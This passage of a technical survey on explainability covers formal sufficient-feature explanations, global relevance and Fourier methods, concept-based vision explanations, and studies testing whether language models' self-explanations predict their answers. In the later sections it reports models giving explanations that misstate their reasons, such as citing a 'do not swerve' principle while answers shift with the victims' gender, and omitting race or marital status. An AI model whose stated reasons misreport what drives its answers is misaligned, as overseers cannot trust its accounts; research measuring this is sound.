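*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also proves that the number of abductive explanations for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features. The bank approves applicants with at least 11 favourable facts out of 21, so an applicant with all 21 has 352,716 abductive explanations, each with 11 facts. A customer who receives one of them might wrongly conclude that the other ten facts did not matter.

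The strictest global version requires one set of features to be sufficient for every input. Bassan and colleagues prove that only one minimal set meets this requirement, and that it contains every feature that can change the output. In the loan model, changing any one of the three facts reverses the decision for some applicant, so the set contains all three. This can help an auditor, because if the set omits gender, then gender never changes the model's decision. But Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the set often includes nearly all the features, in which case it explains little about how the model decides.

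Even checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a neural network's prediction is difficult, because the search for an exception is NP-complete. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) therefore merges neurons that behave alike to form a smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the network's output to rule out irrelevant features. On medium and large networks, its explanations were shorter and took less time to find than those of an earlier method, VERIX+. Better searches can remove unneeded features, but they can't reduce the size of the smallest sufficient set.

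### Local and global relevance

The usual remedy is to allow some exceptions. Koriche and Bounia measure how well a set K of features explains one input x by its local relevance:

local relevance = Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on K )

This is the precision of an anchor that fixes the features in K, and Anchors looks for such sets by sampling. An abductive explanation has a local relevance of 1.

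Their global measure is the average of the local one over all inputs. The global relevance of K is the probability that the model makes the same decision for a randomly picked applicant and a second one picked at random from those who match the first on every feature in K.

The loan model approves 75% of high-income applicants and denies 25%. If K is income alone, the local relevance is therefore 0.75 for those it approves and 0.25 for those it denies, and the average is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The average is the same for low-income applicants, of whom the model approves 25% and denies 75%. If K is income and debt, the two facts favor the same decision for half of the applicants, and the model makes that decision whatever their age, so the local relevance is 1. For the other half, the decision depends on age, so a matching applicant gets the same decision only half the time. The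 average is therefore 0.75. If K is all three facts, the average is 1.

A global explanation has to use the same features for every applicant, while a local one can use different features for each. The table compares the two.

| Features allowed | Best local sets, average relevance | Best global set, relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With two features, every applicant has a perfect local explanation, because at least two of the three facts always agree with the decision. But the pair varies between applicants, and any single pair has a global relevance of only 0.75. For any model, the best local sets do at least as well on average as the best global set of the same size, since one could always use the global set for every input. The difference between the two columns is the average relevance lost by using one set for everyone.

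Relevance differs from fidelity. A reader with a lookup table of the model's most common decision for each income level predicts 75% of decisions correctly, although the relevance of income is only 0.625. In general, the error rate of a reader with such a table is between half the relevance error (one minus the relevance) and all of it. The table also makes the explanation longer than a list of feature names, which doesn't tell the reader what the model does for any combination of values. For five yes-or-no features, the table needs 32 entries.

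### Which explanations are hard to find

For exact sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues show that whether global explanations are harder to find than local ones depends on the model, even though global explanations concern every input.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set for one input | Smallest sufficient set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
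| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Fast" means that an algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

In a linear model, each feature of a given input makes a known contribution to the score, so the local problem is easy, but a global set has to work for every combination of contributions. For a neural network, checking one set is hard both locally and globally, but the local search may also have to consider exponentially many sets. The global search avoids this because there is only one minimal set, which it can find by trying to remove each feature once, in any order.

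Allowing exceptions makes the local problem even harder. Adding a feature to an exactly sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but adding a feature can lower a set's local relevance. For the young applicant with high income and low debt, income alone has a relevance of 0.75. Adding age lowers it to 0.5, because the model approves only half of young people with high incomes. A search that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early.

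Koriche and Bounia review results showing that finding a small set with high local relevance is NP-hard for decision trees and harder for neural networks. For both, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size is NP-hard, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. When α is small, this factor is nearly d, so the guarantee would be little better than listing every feature. These are worst-case results. Anchors often finds usable rules within minutes, but it can't guarantee that they are close to the shortest.

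Bassan and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that adding a feature can never lower global relevance. A search can therefore start with all the features and keep removing the one that matters least, until any further removal would take the relevance below the required level. No smaller subset of the resulting set is sufficient, although the set may be larger than the smallest possible one. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, this search takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. If the features are also independent, a greedy search that adds features comes within a constant factor of the smallest size. Unless P = NP, no such bound is possible for local explanations, even if the dataset contains a single input.

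They also prove that, when features are independent, a feature adds at least as much global relevance to a set as to any of its subsets. In the loan model, the first two features add 0.125 each and the third adds 0.25. Some features are informative only in combination with others, so short global explanations can miss a lot.

Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed dataset includes only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. One of their datasets describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 yes-or-no features, so it contains fewer than 0.1% of the more than one million possible combinations. They therefore study product distributions, in which features are independent and every combination can occur. They prove that an algorithm can, with high probability, find a set of at most k features whose global relevance is within ε of the best possible. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features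 and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. This is practical only for small k, but explanations need to be short anyway.

An explanation that is easy to find need not be faithful. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm finds a set almost as good as the best one of size k, but even the best one may be poor. For the bank that approves applicants when an odd number of ten facts are favourable, every set of nine facts has a global relevance of 0.5, the same as no facts at all.

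### The Fourier method

The algorithm relies on a way of rewriting the model. Count each favourable fact as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, and count approval as +1 and denial as −1. The loan model then becomes

f = ½ income + ½ debt + ½ age − ½ (income × debt × age)

If all three facts are favourable, the formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which means approval. If only age is unfavourable, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, also approval. Every yes-or-no model of yes-or-no features has a formula of this kind, called its Fourier expansion. When each feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia extend the method to features with more values and unequal probabilities.

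They prove that the global relevance of a set K is

relevance(K) = ½ × (1 + the sum of the squared coefficients of all non-constant and constant terms that use only features in K)

For income alone, this is ½ × (1 + ¼) = 0.625. For income and debt, it is ½ × (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 0.75. The best explanation therefore uses the k features that account for the largest share of the squared coefficients.

The full expansion can have very many terms, but since their squares add up to 1, only a few can be large. The algorithm sorts the terms into groups according to which features they use, and estimates the total weight of each group by running the model on pairs of inputs that share some values. It drops groups with little weight and keeps dividing the others until it reaches single terms. It then discards features that contribute little to the terms it found, and tries every set of at most k of the remaining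 ones. It uses only the model's outputs, so, like TREPAN, it works on any classifier.

### What the best features leave unexplained

Koriche and Bounia compared this method with a greedy search, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most. They first tested both methods on artificial models designed to expose the weakness of greedy search. In one, a decoy feature helps on its own, but the rest of the model depends on a group of features that help only when all are present. The Fourier method found the perfect explanation in all 40 runs. When explanations could have three or more features, the greedy search stopped after the decoy in 28 of 30 runs, with an error of 25%.

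The difference was much smaller on real data. For nine datasets, they trained a small neural network and looked for the best sets of one to five features. The Fourier method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs. The greedy search found it in 211, but its error was never more than 1.8 percentage points above the lowest possible, and it took a fraction of a second. With five features, the Fourier method took 4 to 41 minutes.

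Because these datasets have at most 20 features, Koriche and Bounia could also calculate the lowest relevance error that any set of features of a given size can achieve. Relevance error is the chance that the network gives different outputs for two inputs with the same values for the chosen features.

| Dataset | Features | Lowest error, 3 features | Lowest error, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 5.1% | 4.7% |
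| Diabetes | 8 | 15.8% | 7.5% |
| Income | 11 | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 13.9% | 8.0% |
| Rearrest | 13 | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Heart disease | 11 | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 20 | 24.7% | 21.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 32.6% | 24.9% |

A better search could not lower these figures, so they measure the tradeoff itself for this kind of explanation. They vary widely. Five features nearly determine the network's answer on the income data, but on tic-tac-toe, five of the nine squares leave an error of 24.9%. Even a reader with the full 32-row table would mispredict between 12% and 25% of those boards. The low error for bank marketing is less impressive because that network gives the same answer to most inputs, so even an empty explanation would have a low error.

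The figures also depend on treating features as independent, which can produce impossible inputs. On the rearrest data, the best three features are whether a person is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two previous offences. Because the samples set each feature separately, some sampled people are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that this assumption ignores dependencies in real data. The errors for real people could be higher or lower.

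The theorem explains little of these results. The experiments used ε = 0.35, and the relevance error can never exceed 0.5. For four of the nine datasets, the lowest error with five features is above 0.15, so any five features would satisfy the guarantee. The experiments also used one hundredth of the samples the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results, though they are still evidence about how the method performs in practice. With about 60 features, a run takes several hours, and each feature's influence can be so small that the algorithm discards them all.

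### Concepts instead of pixels

Even a small sufficient set of pixels means little to most people. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses concepts such as "forest" or "harbour". The method translates a vision model's internal representation of an image into that of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, where each concept corresponds to a direction. It then erases some concepts, translates the result back, and checks whether the vision model's answer has changed. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the answer when all the others in a vocabulary of 150 to 300 are erased. For one picture of a deer, the concept "forest" was enough to preserve the answer.

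They collected these explanations over groups of images that the model treats the same way, such as all the cats it labels correctly. One image could have hundreds of explanations, but a few were very common. In each of the four groups they discuss in most detail, five explanations were enough to cover every image with at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for long explanations is unnecessary.

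That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. One of their three search methods never looked for sets of more than two concepts, and the others had time or step limits. The definition also favours short sets. If "forest" is enough for an image, then "forest and antlers" doesn't count as an explanation, because it isn't minimal. A longer set therefore loses coverage wherever part of it is enough. Their test of whether explanations carry over to new images has a similar bias, since it treats two sets that differ by one concept as completely different.

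Coverage also has a narrower meaning here than it does for anchors. It is the share of images in a group for which a set is an explanation, and all the images in the group have the same outcome. If "forest" covers most of the correctly labelled deer images, that doesn't show how often the model labels other pictures of forests as deer. Some of the broadest explanations are hard to believe. For satellite images of crops that CLIP labelled correctly, they included "fairy" and "coal". This could mean that the model relies on irrelevant features, or that the words don't match what its internal directions represent.

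Finally, these explanations lack the certainty that abductive explanations should have. Checking every combination of the other concepts would take far too long, so Canizales and colleagues check only the case in which all of them are erased. They assume that if the model keeps its original answer when some concepts are erased, restoring one of them won't change that answer. When they tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, the answer stayed the same in 99% of checks for lakes that one model mistook for pasture, but in only 53% for rivers that another model mistook for crops.

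## Testing what a self-explanation implies about other questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that BLTs contain bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but when asked, it answered "no".

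GPT-4's explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct, so a reader who checked only for those qualities would have found no fault. But its scope is unclear. An anchor lists the conditions under which it applies, and a sufficient set lists the features it fixes, but a prose explanation rarely states which other questions it covers. GPT-4's explanation could apply to BLTs, to all pork, or to all Muslim-majority countries. Chen and colleagues therefore first determine what an explanation implies about other questions, then check whether the model's answers agree.

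### From an explanation to two scores

The model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers have GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, read the explanation and write related questions that it seems to answer. People then judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. The researchers discard the questions for which it implies none, ask the original model the rest, and compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

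The judges decide what follows logically from the explanation, which is meant to leave less room for opinion than a free guess. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks. Judges must accept the explanation's claims even when they are false, but may fill gaps with common knowledge.

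The judges still disagreed about which other questions an explanation answered. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some judges thought it also settled whether turtles outlive sharks, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, since it gave no lifespan for either turtles or sharks. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.50 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

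Suppose n questions remain. For each one, x′, let h(x′) be the answer that a judge infers from the explanation and f(x′) the model's real answer. Then

simulation precision = (1/n) × Σ 1[ h(x′) = f(x′) ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary precision, except that a reader has to decide where the explanation applies. The second score measures how varied the remaining questions are:

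simulation generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of them

Here α is the similarity of two questions. Chen and colleagues tried measuring it by shared word sequences (BLEU), by the angle between the sentences' numerical representations (cosine), and by the share of words in common (Jaccard).

For example, "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six distinct words, ignoring small words like "is" and "to", so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. If these are the only two questions, generality is also 0.5. If "Do shops in Casablanca sell pork belly?" replaces the pepperoni question, the two questions share three of seven words and generality rises to 0.57, even though both now concern the same food in the same city.

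### Precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. In the Stanford Human Preference data, the model reads a post with two replies and picks the more helpful one. The models either reasoned before answering or explained their answers afterwards.

| Task | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, explaining after | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, explaining after |
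|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preference data | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Both models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Each task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The study did not measure what readers could predict without the explanation. Reasoning before answering brought no clear advantage, which surprised the researchers because a model that reasons first has that reasoning available when it produces its answer.

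To check that the score could detect bad explanations, they also made the model justify the wrong answer to StrategyQA questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so readers would have done better to predict the opposite of what these explanations implied. The score can therefore distinguish ordinary explanations from forced ones, but this difference is much larger than the few points between the methods in the table.

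Precision had almost no relation to plausibility. For each question, people rated the plausibility of four explanations, one from each combination of the two models and two methods. The correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.012 or 0.021, depending on the type of correlation. Two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38, so raters partly agreed on which explanations were plausible. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

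Researchers have since tried to train models to give explanations that are consistent with their answers to related questions. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of inconsistency in which a model's explanation is that sparrows can fly because all birds can, but its later answer is that penguins cannot. The researchers trained models on artificial examples with consistent explanations. Relative to its starting level, consistency rose by 10.0% on the four training datasets and by 4.5% on seven others.

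Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built thousands of tests, largely from real user conversations, by editing a prompt and running the model again. Training models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour also improved their predictions on new kinds of test. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

A model can also become more consistent by claiming less. If its explanation says only that sparrows can fly, the explanation implies nothing about penguins, so the model's answers about penguins can't contradict it. A precision score therefore needs to be paired with generality, which measures the explanation's breadth.

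### A correlation near zero

Across the two tasks and three similarity measures, the correlation between generality and precision ranged from −0.007 to 0.048. If more general explanations tend to be less precise, one might expect a clearly negative correlation. The study can't establish that explanations in words avoid this tradeoff, though the lack of such a correlation could suggest it.

Generality measures how much the questions an explanation covers differ from one another, not how many there are. An explanation that implies the answers to only two questions, one about sandwiches in Morocco and one about the weight of a pea, has a generality close to 1, although it covers two questions out of millions. Another explanation might imply the answer to every question of the form "Is it hard to find this pork dish in this Moroccan town?" It covers thousands of questions, but its generality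 is low because they are worded almost identically.

Measuring coverage would require a stated distribution of questions, which the study doesn't give. The judges found that the explanations settled about 59% of the generated StrategyQA questions, but this figure doesn't measure coverage, because the language models were meant to write questions that the explanation would settle.

The study also didn't hold explanation length fixed, and the tradeoff exists only when complexity is limited. In the loan example from the start, the coverage and precision of the three shortest explanations have a correlation of −0.98. Adding the six-condition explanation, which has full coverage and perfect precision, weakens the correlation to −0.41. A mix of short and long explanations could easily show no correlation, even if gaining breadth at any given length always meant losing precision.

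The tradeoff limits how faithful and broadly applicable the best explanation of a given size can be, but the study measured whatever explanations the models happened to write. An explanation can be both narrow and wrong, and if many are far below the limit, their scores are weak evidence of where it lies.

The precision scores on StrategyQA are also noisy, because each explanation gets ten questions and only 59% are testable, which leaves about six answers per score. An explanation whose true precision is 80% would typically score about 16 points too high or too low by chance. This noise weakens any correlation with precision, including that of plausibility, though a very strong one would probably still show.

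Chen and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that an explanation that applies to more varied questions isn't guaranteed to be right about them. The figures support this conclusion, but they neither confirm nor refute the tradeoff.

### The hummingbird, the pea and the dollar bill

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that questions far from the original test the model's knowledge of the world more than its explanation. Their example comes from Chen and colleagues' instructions to the language models that wrote the questions. A model explains that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected answer is "yes" because a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram.

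But the explanation never mentions dollar bills. If the model's answers reflect a belief that a bill weighs 3 grams, it will answer "no", which is consistent with its explanation, but the test will record an error. Conversely, a reader who knows what peas and dollar bills weigh will predict "yes" without any explanation, and if the model also answers "yes", the test will credit the explanation for a fact it didn't supply.

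Chen and colleagues recognized part of this problem. A model that classifies pigs as non-omnivores, they note, could answer that pigs cannot use chopsticks and still be consistent with "omnivores can use chopsticks". They told judges to rely on human knowledge anyway, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long. They also suggest that users could ask the model follow-up questions to find out what it "knows".

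The objection is much weaker for the Casablanca example, where the only missing fact is that pork belly is pork. It gets stronger for more distant questions, which tend to depend on more facts that the explanation leaves out. This is a problem for a measure of breadth, because a broad explanation could lose precision when the model's beliefs differ from the judge's, even if the explanation describes the model's reasoning correctly.

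Some weak evidence suggests that explanations do little to help people predict answers to questions of this kind. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers before and after seeing its explanations. On three sets of questions that language models had written following Chen and colleagues, accuracy went from 56% to 54%, from 46% to 47%, and stayed at 58%. But participants had to guess on every question, including any that the explanation did not settle, and with 100 questions per set the study could have missed a small benefit.

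One remedy is to choose questions where the predictor's own knowledge doesn't help. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. They select questions that the two models would answer differently, so the second model can't succeed just by giving its own answer.

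Before training, the reasoning raised the second model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on both logical entailment problems and questions about justice. After training, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on entailment and 3 points on justice. Training brought no improvement on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. This remedy gives the reasoning no credit for knowledge that both models share, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection, that the answer may still depend on a belief the reasoning never mentions. That may be why training worked better on tasks that mostly require applying a procedure.

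### Explanations of generated text

Questions with two possible answers are a convenient special case, but language models mostly write longer text. No explanation could let a reader predict a whole news summary word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, ask only whether an explanation narrows down what the text will contain.

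They split each explanation into small units of information. For a news summary, these might be "the key event" and "quotes". A new article is testable if it contains all the units, and the precision is then

precision = units that appear in the model's new summary / all units in the explanation

The second task is medical advice, where the units are either patient details, which determine whether a new question is testable, or suggestions, which determine precision. Human judges gave GPT-4 Turbo's explanations the following scores, with generality based on cosine similarity.

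| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Reasoning first | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Explaining after | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Reasoning first | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Explaining after | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger test, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, gave similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Precision was between 0.66 and 0.93 for news and between 0.46 and 0.66 for medical advice. Generality was about three times as high for news as for medical advice.

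The broader explanations were also more precise, which appears to reverse the tradeoff, but the researchers had asked for this difference in breadth. Their instructions for news required abstract explanations that revealed nothing about the article, while those for medicine asked for the important details of the case.

The news explanations may also have high precision because they are vague. The instructions gave the models a sample explanation to imitate, which advised starting with the subject's key decision, then giving the factors behind the event's success and the major outcomes. Most competent summaries of a suitable article would do this. The precision formula counts only whether a unit appears in the output, not how much it narrows the possibilities, so an explanation in this style can score well without distinguishing one model from another.

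The medical explanations failed in a more informative way. Limpijankit and colleagues describe a user who sometimes has chest pain during exercise, whom a model might advise to warm up properly and exercise less intensely. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise them to stop taking it. The advice changes even though every detail of the first question is still there, so the listed details are not sufficient for the original advice. To make them sufficient, an explanation would have to rule out caffeine and anything else that could change the advice.

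Some of the gap may come from the measurement. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions were testable. But when the researchers generated new outputs with the original explanation in view, precision was 1.00, which they take as evidence that the low medical scores reflect the model's failure to follow its explanations. They still conclude that the test suits skill-based tasks, such as summarising, better than knowledge-based ones.

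### Reasoning that carries over to other models

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ask whether reasoning written by one model leads other models to the same answer on the same problem. This is a different sense of "generalize", because reasoning that works across models may still apply to only one input.

Researchers took reasoning from one model, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted the rest where a second model would normally write its own. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 100 medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. On a task where models work out an instruction from examples, it rose from 54% to 62% with reasoning that several models had written together, sentence by sentence.

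Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. In the medical test, no method raised average accuracy above 40%. Models can't agree on the right answer more often than they give it, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must have been on the same wrong answer. Training can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. After reinforcement learning, one small model's reasoning led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy with that reasoning barely changed, from 30% to 29%.

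In a survey of 15 researchers, the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement between models also got better ratings for clarity. The survey compared only four kinds, and participants rated the reasoning without having to use it.

Pal and colleagues rightly keep this property separate from faithfulness. If five models draw the same conclusion from GPT-4's remarks about pork, the remarks are clear, but GPT-4 may still contradict that conclusion when asked about pork belly. In the test by Chen and colleagues, transfer concerns how the reader gets from the explanation to a prediction, not whether the prediction matches the model's real answer.

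Transfer between models can nevertheless help separate knowledge about a task from knowledge about a model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language model the step-by-step reasoning that Llama 3 had written about one question on a Wikipedia passage, then had it predict answers to another question on the same passage. The reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 points when the predictions were about Llama 3 itself, and by 18.2 points on average when they were about two other models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore remained when the reasoning came from a model other than the one being predicted. The reasoning probably supplied mostly information about the passage, which helps predict any model that reads it.

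## How well self-explanations predict answers on nearby inputs

Mayne and colleagues object to follow-up questions as distant from the original as the one about the dollar bill, so they test with new questions close to the original. They treat a self-explanation much like LIME's formula, as a simple approximation of the model around one input, except that the model itself generates the explanation, in words. If a model's explanation attributes a heart disease diagnosis to the patient's age, a doctor should be able to predict the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

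### Pairs of similar cases

The test uses seven datasets. Six are tables covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who leave a company, incomes in the 1994 US census, and a bank's marketing campaign. The researchers grouped the numbers into ranges, such as ages 25 to 54, and turned each row into a short description. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups of people.

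For each case from a table, they looked for other rows that differed in at most two features. Using real rows avoids the impossible cases that automatic edits can produce, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. They also ensured that each set of neighbours included both outcomes. In Moral Machines, the two dilemmas in a pair involve the same kinds of people in different numbers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000.

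Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the cases, explained their answers and listed the factors that mattered most. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to the second case in a pair. They guessed once from only the first case and the model's answer to it, and once with the explanation as well.

Poché and colleagues found that explanations made the clearest difference on hard tasks, where a predictor can't succeed just by working out the right answer. These tasks are also hard in that sense. Qwen3-32B was right only 55% of the time on average across the six tables, so knowing the right answer is little help in predicting the model's answer.

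### How much of the gap explanations close

The main measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This removed 35.6% of their errors, so NSG is 35.6%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction with explanations, 0% means no benefit, and a negative value means that explanations made the predictions worse.

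The table shows seven of the 18 models. The last column is the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
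| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its answers on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. The smallest models did worst, but size made little difference beyond that. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer also had little effect.

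NSG varied more between datasets than between the larger models. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where some models' explanations increased the predictors' errors, by 30% for Gemma 3 12B. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes and found NSGs of 9.4% and 2.9%. Models may explain ethical judgements less faithfully than medical ones, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

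### What the predictors gain

Much of the benefit comes from making the predictors less likely to predict a new answer just because the case changed. When the explained model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B, acting as a predictor, wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. Its accuracy improved by 18.4 points on these pairs but by only 11.9 points over all pairs, so it must have improved by less than 11.9 points on the pairs where the answer did change. If the explained models kept their answers on more than about 65% of pairs, this predictor became worse at spotting changes.

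The other four predictors show the same imbalance. An explanation may work partly by making the first answer seem firmer, so the predictor expects to see it again. A useful comparison would be a predictor that always guesses "no change" without using an explanation.

The benefit also depends on the predictor. Explanations removed about a third of the errors of the three weaker predictors, but slightly under a quarter of the errors of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were already more accurate without explanations. These two made predictions on a smaller sample of pairs. NSG adjusts for good predictors having less room to improve, but the score still depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

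### Explanations that mislead every predictor

All five predictors guessed wrong after reading roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these cases highly misleading. The label is slightly too strong, because a case can meet the definition even if the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

The clearest example comes from Moral Machines. A car carrying four men can continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a "principle of not taking active measures" that directly harm others. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A reader of either explanation would expect the car to continue again, but both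 models chose to swerve.

The men die in both versions, so "spare the women" fits these answers better than "do not swerve". Neither explanation mentioned the victims' gender as a reason. Two answers from each model are too few to show that it follows a rule about gender, but they contradict the rule it gave.

Another explanation failed by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman with the same job. Its first explanation mentioned the pay gap between men and women, but not race or marital status. Both features differed between the two women, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

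Despite such cases, the overall pattern doesn't suggest that models mainly hide social bias. On the income data, misleading explanations were more likely when a person's education or occupation was changed, but not when their race, sex or age was. On the breast cancer data, a misleading explanation was 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

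### The gain falls with distance

The paired cases so far differed in at most two features. To test how far an explanation applies, Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with pairs that differed in up to one, three or five features. They used explanations from Qwen3-32B, four of the predictors, and 500 pairs from each of the six tables. NSG fell steadily as the number of changed features grew.

This is more direct evidence of a tradeoff in natural-language explanations than the near-zero correlation Chen and colleagues found between generality and precision, because the model, tasks and explanation style stay the same and only the distance to the new case varies. It is the natural-language counterpart of the shrinking-circles experiment by Poyiadzi and colleagues.

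The loan model illustrates one possible cause. Suppose it approves the young applicant with high income and low debt, and gives the explanation "because income is high and debt is low". A reader takes this to mean that approval requires both, and so predicts all three possible cases correctly when one fact changes, but only one of the three when two facts change. The reader expects the model to reject an older applicant who has low debt but a low income, or a high income but high debt. The model approves both because each still has two favourable facts. The explanation left out age because age made no difference as long as income and debt stayed favourable.

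An explanation can also become less useful without being wrong. The more features change, the more likely it is that at least one of them is missing from the explanation. An anchor would not apply to such a case, but these predictors had to answer anyway. The falling gain therefore combines a loss of precision, where the explanation implies a wrong answer, with a loss of coverage, where it doesn't determine an answer.

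The predictors are a third possible cause. Explanations helped them less when the model's answer changed, and the answer presumably changes more often as the cases grow less alike. NSG would then fall with distance even if the explanations described the model equally well everywhere. To tell these causes apart, a study would need to score changed and unchanged answers separately at each distance and let predictors abstain.

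The experiment is also small. It covers one model, which was also one of the four predictors, and only tables with eight to 13 features. Five changes alter more than half of a diabetes record, so the widest neighbourhoods in that dataset contain patients who have little in common with the original one. The prompts asked the model to explain a single case, so the experiment didn't test how well it could describe its behaviour over a wider region.

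### Explanations written by other models

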